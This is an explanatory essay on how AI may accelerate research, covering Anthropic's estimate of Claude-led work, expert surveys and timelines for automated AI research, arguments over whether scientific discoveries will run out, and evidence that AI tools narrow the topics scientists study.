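Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its estimate, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and these might share a bias towards counting it as Claude's. That bias would inflate the figure in every month, but it would not by itself produce such a steep rise.

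Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research, which fits the 26% figure quite well. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. This calculation is rough, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and 26% of the work may not have taken 26% of the time.

In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI does not yet contribute enough to AI research to create a self-sustaining software feedback loop. A company can get a lot of useful work from AI and still be well short of that point, especially while it is also buying more computers.

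In other software, a large gain in one kind of work can shrink before it reaches the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise in proportion either.

The difference may be partly a delay, since large programs take time to finish. Programmers may also use AI to polish existing software or try out ideas they never release, which has some value. But if writing code had been the main obstacle, releases should have risen much more. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and make the parts work together, and AI that mainly writes code speeds up these steps less.

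### What the announcements leave out

Companies choose which results to announce, and they rarely report their failures. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each result. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Solving ten of twelve problems would be far more impressive than solving ten of a thousand.

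OpenAI's October release was better in this respect because the company said how many problems it had posed, but it did not say which ones the model had failed to solve. With that list, mathematicians could find out whether the failures were mostly in certain fields or were problems that need a new theory rather than a clever combination of known methods. The second possibility matters a great deal for forecasts about science, and a list of successes cannot rule it out.

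Disputes over credit also affect estimates of speed. Several experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the August results (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). OpenAI says it began its Navier–Stokes work after hearing a rumour that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Alpöge and Buckmaster later alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Even on OpenAI's account, the 88 hours do not include the human work that made the problem look ready to be solved. A rumour that somebody has succeeded helps a researcher decide where to use 10,000 agents.

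Counts of papers are even less reliable as a measure of progress. OpenAI's October release contains 722 manuscripts, or 372 results if those on the same problem are grouped, and about 234 claimed full solutions. In all three counts, a minor counterexample adds as much as a proof that might win a Fields Medal.

Mathematicians also disagree with the companies about what a solution is for. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medalists published an open letter warning that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues later signed it. A hard problem can be valuable because people invent methods while failing to solve it. An AI proof may also contain new methods, but mathematicians have to extract them, and with hundreds of long papers arriving at once, they will get to most of the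 papers slowly or not at all.

Later use would be a better measure of AI's contribution to science than the number of announcements. AlphaFold has predicted 200 million structures, and its contribution is clear because biologists now routinely consult those predictions when they plan experiments. For the proofs of 2026, the same measure would be how often other mathematicians or AI systems use them to solve problems that nobody could solve before.

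## What experts forecast about the pace after automation

Several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters how fast they expect science to move once machines do nearly all the research. The answers are hard to compare because some concern technology as a whole and others only AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. The questions about pace concern what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

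In one question, respondents read an argument and judged how likely it was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and this "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Respondents also estimated the chance of AI vastly better than people and of explosive progress, meaning a dramatic rise in the worldwide rate of technological advance. Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each survey. The table gives the median answers.

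| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Researchers disagree about the argument, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of being broadly correct. Because the argument is only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster, someone who thinks it probably won't can still call the argument broadly correct. Grace and colleagues nevertheless describe the answers as the chance that progress will become that fast within five years of HLMI.

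The questions about 2 and 30 years are more direct requests for a forecast. But the survey defines HLMI by what machines could do, even if no one uses them, so some respondents may have given 20% for two years because they expect adoption to take longer. Respondents also thought explosive progress was more likely than vastly superhuman AI. On that view, technological progress could speed up greatly without superintelligence, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario.

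Another result fits less well with a software feedback loop. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade if there had been half as much of each of five inputs. They thought the falling cost of computing had mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least. If they are right, adding artificial researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the feedback loop argument suggests. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

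AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the systems and results of the last two years. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives figures that can be compared with those from 2023.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
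| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

The last two rows describe almost the same event, yet their dates are 69 years apart in the first survey and 56 in the second. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found that people asked for the year when HLMI would reach a given probability put it 17 years away, while people asked for its probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to when an acceleration would start, even if their answers about what follows HLMI are sound. Wording does not always matter so much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four different questions about human extinction or similar outcomes produced medians of 5% or 10%.

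With response rates this low, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its list. Those researchers have seen the newest systems but also have the largest stake in them.

The term "intelligence explosion" adds to the confusion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defined it as explosive growth in AI capabilities "beyond our comprehension". A researcher who expects progress to become twelve times faster and then level off might accept AI Impacts' argument and still predict no intelligence explosion under that definition.

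### A panel with a track record

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys the same panel repeatedly to compare its forecasts with what later happens. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The institute also surveys superforecasters, most of whom earned the title through accuracy in a US government tournament or on a public forecasting site.

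One of its questions, which describes three scenarios for AI by 2030, comes close to covering the speed of science. In the "rapid" scenario, AI reduces years of research to days or weeks, while in the "slow" one it is a useful assistant that does not transform much. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the experts put the probability at 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

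The institute asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match to reality, so these figures are not quite probabilities. An expert who is certain that 23% will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. The chosen scenario may also match reality only loosely, since research that takes months instead of years might be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others. After a reader objected, the institute agreed to make clear that the figures refer to the best-matching scenario.

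Forecasts about mathematics have turned out much too cautious. In August and September 2025, the panel's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a quarter of the experts put the probability by 2040 at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived about 14 months after the survey closed. One event cannot refute a 30% forecast, but respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had also expected it to take 27 years for AI to reach a 50% chance of solving such problems.

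Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard coding problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. But the institute had already found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, so bad luck is a less likely explanation for this error.

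Experts and superforecasters give similar forecasts on most of the panel's questions. Where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. Being too cautious about AI's abilities does not show that either group is too cautious about science in general. A forecaster can expect AI to prove theorems later than it does and still be right about how long it takes to test a drug.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

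The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published a much more detailed timetable. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second is superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

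In December 2025, the model's central dates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, just over three years later, according to 一色's Japanese trade article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, in which experts expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take up to 30 years. The two forecasts start from different milestones, but most of the contrast comes from the newer model's strong assumption that AI will speed up its own development, although the model does allow for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

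*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) has since moved Daniel Kokotajlo's personal estimate for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had come to think that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months, and that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year of work instead of three. At that doubling time, lowering the threshold from three years to one by itself makes the date about six months earlier, and nobody has measured what the threshold should be.

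The group acknowledges this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), where it says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how long the extra speed takes to double. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed would be 0.5. Three doublings would raise it to 4, making programmers 5 times as fast.

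The forecasts became much more dramatic in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress about 1.7-fold (2 to the power 0.8). They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

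This change depends heavily on one company and one rough estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. Two months earlier, Anthropic itself had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Other forecasters are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more sceptical about a broader milestone, AI that beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives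 this century at all. Readers can't tell from these medians which step the panel doubts, but they can change an assumption in the AI Futures model and see how its forecast changes.

### Tenfold faster in 17 months

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues counts time from a later point, when AI already does all AI research. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

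Chan and colleagues base their estimate of a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half on averages of earlier results for three fields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, which they use as the length of the first doubling. The next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, which take 17 months in total, progress is more than ten times faster.

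A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times faster, the opposite of a stepping-on-toes effect. The table repeats the calculation with the λ of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, first with the same r and then with a lower one.

| λ | r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
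| 0.75 | 1.39 | 30 months | 60,000-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 7 years | 5 × 10^14-fold |

The lower λ delays the acceleration by only a year or so. The value of r matters far more. For two of the three fields, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would never accelerate. Software may also run out of possible improvements long before reaching the gain in the last row.

The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which would slow the acceleration, and the sudden growth in research staff when automation is complete, which would increase it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10^13 tokens a day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than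 today's systems.

All this concerns AI progress, and the paper is much less definite about other technologies. It says that AI could bring medical cures and even atom-by-atom manufacturing forward by years or decades. But it grants that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining special materials and complying with regulation all take time. These views are compatible with Amodei's guess of a roughly tenfold acceleration in biology, but also with a much smaller one.

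### Why the forecasts are hard to check

Forecasters usually learn how far to trust their judgement by comparing their past predictions with events. They cannot do this for the pace of research after automation, because automated research has never happened. Past forecasts of AI's abilities show only how well people can predict when automation will arrive, and that record is mixed. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

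A 1960 forecast with similar mathematics failed because people started having fewer children. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had found that two thousand years of world population fitted a curve that rises ever faster, reaching infinity on a definite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of Chan and colleagues' feedback loop, gives that date as Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Chan and colleagues warn that their own equation is based on economies growing by a few per cent a year and may not hold at far higher rates.

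Many forecasters also have something to gain. Employees of AI companies may benefit if investors expect an enormous acceleration, and people known for predicting one may find it hard to change their minds. But the incentives do not all push the same way. Chan and colleagues, who include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, call on governments to consider making AI companies report how far they have automated their research. Ignoring insiders would also mean ignoring most of the relevant data, since the companies use new systems internally before anyone else sees them.

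Conditional forecasts would be easier to check. METR (2025) piloted these with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict the acceleration of AI and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. If one of those conditions is met, researchers can see whose expectations about the next few years were right before they know how far the acceleration will go.

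## Whether fundamental discoveries run out

If the number of important discoveries is finite, faster researchers will run out of them sooner, and a short burst of extraordinary progress might be followed by centuries with very little. Several scientists argued long before today's AI that the number is finite, at least for the basic laws of nature.

### Why they might run out

The physicist Richard Feynman (1965), in *The Character of Physical Law*, compared the search for those laws to the discovery of America: "you only discover it once". He doubted that physicists would still be finding new laws in a thousand years, and described two ways the search could end:

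- Physicists find all the laws, and everything they calculate from them agrees with experiment.
- Experiments become ever harder and more expensive. Physicists can explain 99.9% of phenomena, but there is always some newly found exception, and progress gets slower and duller.

Faster thinking would make the first ending come sooner. It would matter less in the second case, where experiments limit the speed of discovery, unless it also made experiments cheaper.

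Feynman's reasons for expecting an end are weak. He compared discovering physical laws to discovering America, but explorers could find out how big America was, and nobody knows how many levels of physical law there are. He also thought that an endless series of levels would become boring, which is no evidence that the series ends. In the same lecture, he explained that Newton's theory of gravity predicted the planets' motions almost perfectly, but that correcting a tiny error in Mercury's orbit required completely different ideas about space and time. A theory that explains 99.9% of phenomena could still be wrong about something basic.

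The molecular biologist Gunther Stent (1969), in *The Coming of the Golden Age*, extended the claim to all the arts and sciences. According to a review by the Caltech professors Dickerson and Delbruck, Stent believed that chemistry and biology had no deep problems left, or soon would have none. He thought physics had no natural end, but experiments were becoming too expensive, and it was less and less clear what physicists were trying to find out. He thought mathematics had no end either, but evolution might not have equipped the human brain for its future problems. Stent also expected people to lose interest in research once they no longer had to fear hunger, cold and disease.

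Dickerson complained that Stent was inconsistent in predicting that biology would end because its subject is finite and physics because its subject is infinite. Stent could answer that a science can end for either reason. A better objection is that people's idea of progress can go out of date. After the first farmers had domesticated the most useful plants and animals, someone who measured progress by the number of newly domesticated species would have concluded that progress was over. But farming produced the surplus that later supported craftsmen, cities and writing.

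John Horgan, a science journalist, took up the argument after reading Stent, according to a Salon (1996) review of his book *The End of Science*. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, Horgan (1997) argues that the greatest obstacle to science is its past success. Scientists already know the basic particles and forces and the outline of history from the big bang to human beings. He thinks this picture is essentially true and will still be accepted in a thousand years, so later research can mostly just fill in details.

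In APS's *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, Horgan quotes Feynman's remark that the age of discovering the fundamental laws "will never come again". But Feynman did not think that age was over in 1964, because he adds, "I don't mean we're finished," in the transcript of his lecture *Seeking New Laws*.

Horgan considers a theory more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics and general relativity apply everywhere and always, so a later theory could not easily be more fundamental by this standard. But a new theory could apply just as widely and be more accurate. Physicists have good reason to expect one, because they have not managed to combine quantum mechanics and general relativity into a consistent account of gravity at very small scales.

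In 1998, the year after Horgan's essay, two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which hardly anyone had expected. Horgan could reply that Einstein's equations already allowed for this. When Park, Leahey and Funk gave the detection of gravitational waves as an example of recent disruptive science, he similarly pointed out in *Huge Study Confirms Science Ending! (Sort Of)* that Einstein had predicted the waves a century earlier. This standard is so strict that almost any new observation counts as a detail.

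A field can also stall while it still has plenty to discover. In Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*, the physicist Peter Woit says that Horgan had a good case about theoretical particle physics in 1996. But the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks there is more to find, and she blames physicists' methods for the lack of progress. If she is right, a better researcher could restart progress. Falling research productivity does not show which of them is right, since it could result from bad methods, harder problems or fewer discoveries left to make.

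Several of these arguments are about people rather than nature. Stent's worry about the human brain would not apply to a superintelligence, and prosperity would not necessarily make it less curious. The argument that there is only so much to find would still apply.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) expects "objective interestingness" to peak around the development of superintelligence (quoted in steve.blog, 2024). It might stay extremely high for about a decade and then gradually fall below its level in even the more stagnant periods of human history, because the most important discoveries may have happened by then.

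Bostrom is more careful elsewhere in the book. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes his remark that the supply of "human-accessible profound truths might be limited", which leaves open whether machines could keep finding truths too difficult for people. He also compares a civilization that has stopped advancing to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing while its rules stay the same. In another passage that steve.blog quotes, he says science is less likely to run out of material if it studies continually changing patterns rather than timeless conditions.

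### Why they might not

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people will always be near the start of what they can know. He thinks problems are inevitable, because every explanation contains errors and gaps, and each improvement reveals new ones. He also thinks problems are soluble, because people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they acquire the right knowledge.

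Deutsch has good reason to distrust anyone who declares a theory final, because people have often mistaken a good approximation for the whole truth. But a theory that might be wrong can still be true, so physicists could find the correct basic laws without ever being certain of them. Deutsch's argument also doesn't show that later problems will be as deep as earlier ones, since an endless series of problems could consist of smaller and smaller corrections.

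In *Question Dynamics*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher gives a more specific reason why questions might never end. Every question takes something for granted, and new knowledge gives people new things to take for granted. For example, nobody could ask how heavy an electron is before anyone had thought of electrons. Rescher's own example, described in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*, is that the ancient Romans could not have predicted the effects of electronic computers because they had never imagined such machines. Rescher calls this tendency the principle of question-proliferation. The idea goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who wrote, in a passage quoted by Younis (2010), that each answer drawn from experience "begets a fresh question".

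Horgan accepts that answers raise new questions, but he thinks most of the answerable ones are about details, such as whether human ancestors first walked upright three or four million years ago. He thinks the deep ones, such as why the big bang happened, are unanswerable. This reply works against an argument that only counts questions, but Horgan cannot show that the deep questions will stay unanswerable. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to find out from starlight.

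Rescher also thinks that scientists are in an arms race with nature. Once they have learned what one generation of instruments can reveal, they need more powerful ones, and the cost rises exponentially with each step. Suppose each step costs ten times as much as the last. If an economy grows 2% a year and spends a constant share on science, a step takes about 116 years. If output doubles every year, a step takes just over three years. But even using the Sun's entire output, 19 trillion times humanity's present energy use, would allow only about 13 steps. Together, Rescher's two claims suggest that science will never run out of questions, but that limited resources will restrict how many can be answered.

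Against Bostrom, steve.blog argues that every new idea combines older ones, so each idea increases the number of possible new ones. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, or about 10^30 sets of any size. This is a good reason to think that people will never try every combination. But most combinations are worthless, and many of the useful ones do the same job, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to how many important discoveries remain.

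### Gödel's theorem and the end of physics

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that physics cannot end because mathematics cannot. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. As Feferman explains in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2006), the theorem applies to formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check. If such a system is consistent and includes the usual axioms for whole numbers, it cannot prove every true statement about whole numbers.

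Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence D that is true exactly when the system has no proof of D. If the system could prove D, it could also prove that D has a proof, and it would contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove D, which means D is true. Mathematicians can add D as a new axiom, but the larger system has its own unprovable sentence, so pure mathematics will always need new axioms.

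In a 2004 review of a book by the physicist Brian Greene, Dyson applied Gödel's theorem to physics. He reasoned that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that include the rules of mathematics, so the theorem applies to them too. *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (Silver, 2004) quotes his conclusion that even within the basic equations of physics "our knowledge will always be incomplete".

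The logician Solomon Feferman objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the laws of physics could still be complete. If physicists wrote all their laws as a formal system, that system would leave some statements undecided, but the undecided statements that Gödel's theorem guarantees are about whole numbers. Feferman added that physics needs only a small part of mathematics. He had already conjectured that all the mathematics science uses fits into a system that can prove nothing about whole numbers beyond what the usual axioms prove.

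John McCarthy (2004), in a posting also titled *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, illustrated the point with the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Patterns on the grid can work as computers and copy themselves, so a large enough grid could in principle contain physicists. These physicists could complete their physics by correctly guessing this rule, but their mathematics would be as endless as ours.

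Dyson gave up the argument from Gödel's theorem but still held that science is inexhaustible, and he thanked Feferman for explaining that nobody needs the theorem to see this. He had long wanted it to be true, and wrote in *Infinite in All Directions* (Dyson, 1988) that he would be disappointed if a finite set of equations described all of physical reality. Greene disagreed with him less than Dyson had thought. He replied that the search for the basic constituents and laws may one day end, but that this search is only one part of science, which is probably endless.

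Gödel's theorem has a close analogue in physics. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can determine whether an idealized, infinitely large material has a spectral gap, an energy difference between its lowest state and the states above it. Researchers who knew every law governing such materials could still need to find a new argument for one case after another. The result concerns what follows from the laws, so it doesn't prevent anyone from discovering all of them.

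### Five kinds of fact

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which facts people are talking about.

| Kind of fact | Example | Could researchers find them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laws | How gravity works at the smallest scales | Perhaps, but they could never be certain that they had |
| Consequences of the laws | How a particular protein folds | No, because there are always more cases to work out |
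| Contingent history | When human ancestors first walked upright | No, because some events left no trace and new ones keep happening |
| Mathematics | Whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 | No |
| Feasible designs | The best battery made from common materials | The main capabilities perhaps, but not every design |

Feynman and Horgan's case that discoveries will run out is strongest for basic laws, while Dyson and Rescher's case that they won't is strongest for mathematics and the consequences of those laws. Someone can therefore accept that fundamental physics will end and still expect science to continue as long as there are scientists.

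An endless supply of facts has little value if nearly all of them are trivial. A mathematician could spend eternity adding pairs of numbers that nobody had added before. Feferman points out that any accepted set of axioms has infinitely many consequences, and that finding the important ones takes creativity more often than new axioms. But nobody has shown how many important consequences there are.

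Designs matter most for technological maturity. A protein of 100 amino acids can have any of about 10^130 sequences, since each position can hold any of 20 kinds. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need about 10^72 years to list them at one per operation. But a civilization does not need the whole list to make a protein for each important purpose. The Technological Completion Conjecture concerns important basic capabilities, so a civilization could obtain all of those and still never run out of new designs. At that stage, a better design might save a little energy or material but would not let anyone do anything really new.

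### Two simple models

The following models are illustrations, not forecasts. They show how much depends on whether discoveries create new questions.

In the first model, the stock is fixed and researchers find 1% of the remaining facts each year:

share found after n years = 1 − 0.99^n

They find half of the facts in 69 years, 90% in about 230 years and 99% in about 460. If research runs 100 times faster, they find half in about eight months, 90% in 2.3 years and 99% in 4.6 years.

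After those 4.6 years, only a hundredth of the stock remains, so researchers working 100 times faster find no more facts per year than researchers at the ordinary speed did at the start. After ten years, they find about 1/230 of that number. This resembles Bostrom's decade of extraordinary interest followed by a long decline, but only because of the chosen numbers. At ten times the ordinary speed, for example, finding 90% of the facts would take 23 years.

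The model assumes that the last facts are no harder to find than the first, which is doubtful given the history of research. If they are harder, the decline starts earlier and lasts longer. The model also assumes that everything speeds up equally, including experiments. It works best for a fixed list of problems, such as those Paul Erdős posed before he died in 1996, because each solution leaves fewer to solve.

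In the second model, each answer raises new answerable questions. Answering a question removes one from the stock and adds m new ones on average. If m is less than 1, the stock eventually runs out:

total questions answered = questions at the start ÷ (1 − m)

With m = 0.9, researchers answer ten times as many questions as they started with, and with m = 0.99, a hundred times as many. If m is 1 or more, the stock may never run out, however fast researchers work. Faster work then produces more answers per year and, if m is above 1, makes the stock grow faster. If m is exactly 1 and the number of new questions varies at random, the stock will eventually run out by chance, but a large stock would probably last a very long time.

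Questions can multiply forever while their importance shrinks. Suppose each answer raises two new questions, each 40% as important as the one before. The number of questions doubles with every generation, but their combined importance falls to 80% of the previous generation's. The total importance of all generations is then only five times that of the first. Rescher's claim that questions never end and Horgan's claim that most of the important answers come early would both be true.

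Nobody has measured m for science as a whole. Mathematicians could start with the proofs of 2026 by counting how many new problems each one leads to and how many of those are later solved. Measuring importance would be much harder, because a question that looks minor can turn out to matter a great deal, as the error in Mercury's predicted orbit did.

### Observations that thought cannot replace

Some questions that look answerable depend on evidence nobody has. If a star 600 light years away exploded today, no one on Earth could find out until the 2620s. A superintelligence could calculate whether the star was likely to explode, but if its calculations left both outcomes possible, more thinking would not show which had happened.

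Some evidence will stay out of reach however long scientists wait. If the expansion of the universe keeps speeding up, as cosmologists expect, light leaving today from a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away will never reach us. Astronomers can see many of those galaxies by light that left long ago, but they will never see them as they are now. Other evidence once existed nearby but has disappeared. The first living cells on Earth probably left no identifiable remains, so chemists may learn several ways life could have started without ever knowing which one it was.

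Some experiments require energies that machines may never produce. String theory describes particles as vibrating strings that are far too small for any existing instrument to detect. Horgan reports that studying them directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light years around. Since nothing travels faster than light, a particle would need at least 1,000 years to complete one lap, and physicists who thought faster would still have to wait that long. A better method of acceleration might make the machine much smaller, but nobody knows whether it could make it small enough to build.

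Gravity may have a similar limit. Most physicists expect it to have its own particle, the graviton, just as light has the photon. The posting *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (Fallis, 2004) quotes Dyson's view that observing single gravitons is probably "impossible in principle". If so, no observation could decide between two theories that differ only in what they predict about single gravitons.

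A very good researcher could sometimes get around these limits with indirect evidence. Physicists accepted atoms decades before anyone could make an image of one, partly because Einstein calculated in 1905 how invisible molecules would jostle a visible grain. The early universe reached energies far beyond those of any accelerator, and it may have left traces in the sky that nobody has recognized yet. A superintelligence might be far better than people at finding such traces, but it could only find those that exist and have reached its instruments. If two theories predict identical traces, it would have no evidence for choosing between them.

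## What inquiry would turn to and who would direct it

If thinking becomes easy while observation and testing stay slow, somebody has to decide how to divide telescopes, laboratories and trial patients among research questions. Scientists' current use of AI provides some evidence of how it affects that choice.

### What scientists study when they use AI

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They released the study in 2024, later extended it, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, including older kinds of machine learning, from their titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

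Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. They also took about 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others. This may be because more productive scientists take up AI sooner. The gap in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people in similar early-career positions, but they say they cannot fully establish the cause.

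To see what scientists studied collectively, they used another language model to map papers so that those on similar subjects were close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured how wide a range of subjects each sample covered. The range was typically 4.63% narrower for samples of AI papers than for samples of other papers. This held in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often, which suggests that many people were working around the same popular results without building on one another's work.

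A difference of 4.63% is small, and it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed, since more than 99% of the papers did not use AI. Some of the difference could come from wording, because a language model may rate two abstracts as similar when both mention neural networks, even if one is about asthma and the other about liver tumours. Any single tool probably has a similar effect, and biologists who use electron microscopes presumably study a narrower range of topics than biologists in general.

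Hao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the narrowing. How much AI researchers used on a topic was related to the amount of available data, but had almost nothing to do with the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. This suggests that the narrowing occurs mostly because current tools suit some problems better than others. Most of the AI in the study finds patterns in large collections of data, and there is little data on, say, how life began. A system that could design and run its own experiments would not have to limit itself to problems with existing data.

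More capable AI would not remove the other pressure on scientists, which comes from their careers. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a page about the same project, predicts that incentives will keep pushing scientists to improve on what they already know unless someone deliberately intervenes.

### Ideas ahead of tests

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports the mathematician's view that as ideas come to take almost no effort to generate, checking them becomes the bottleneck. Tao compares AI with the first cars, which were faster than any earlier transport but clogged roads built for people and horses.

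Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and one in a hundred of the available hypotheses is true. If it chooses at random, it confirms one about every ten years, and adding a million more hypotheses of the same quality doesn't change that rate. If AI can sort the hypotheses so that one in five of those it recommends is true, the laboratory confirms two a year. Theorists would therefore have good reason to spend less time producing theories and more time working out which experiment would rule out the most theories.

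Uneven acceleration also changes when an experiment should start. Suppose a sky survey takes five years with today's telescopes, and telescopes double in speed every year. If astronomers wait 1.8 years to start, the survey takes only 1.4 years, so they finish in 3.2 years instead of five. Chris Gottbrath and four other astronomers made the same argument in 1999 about long calculations on computers that keep improving.

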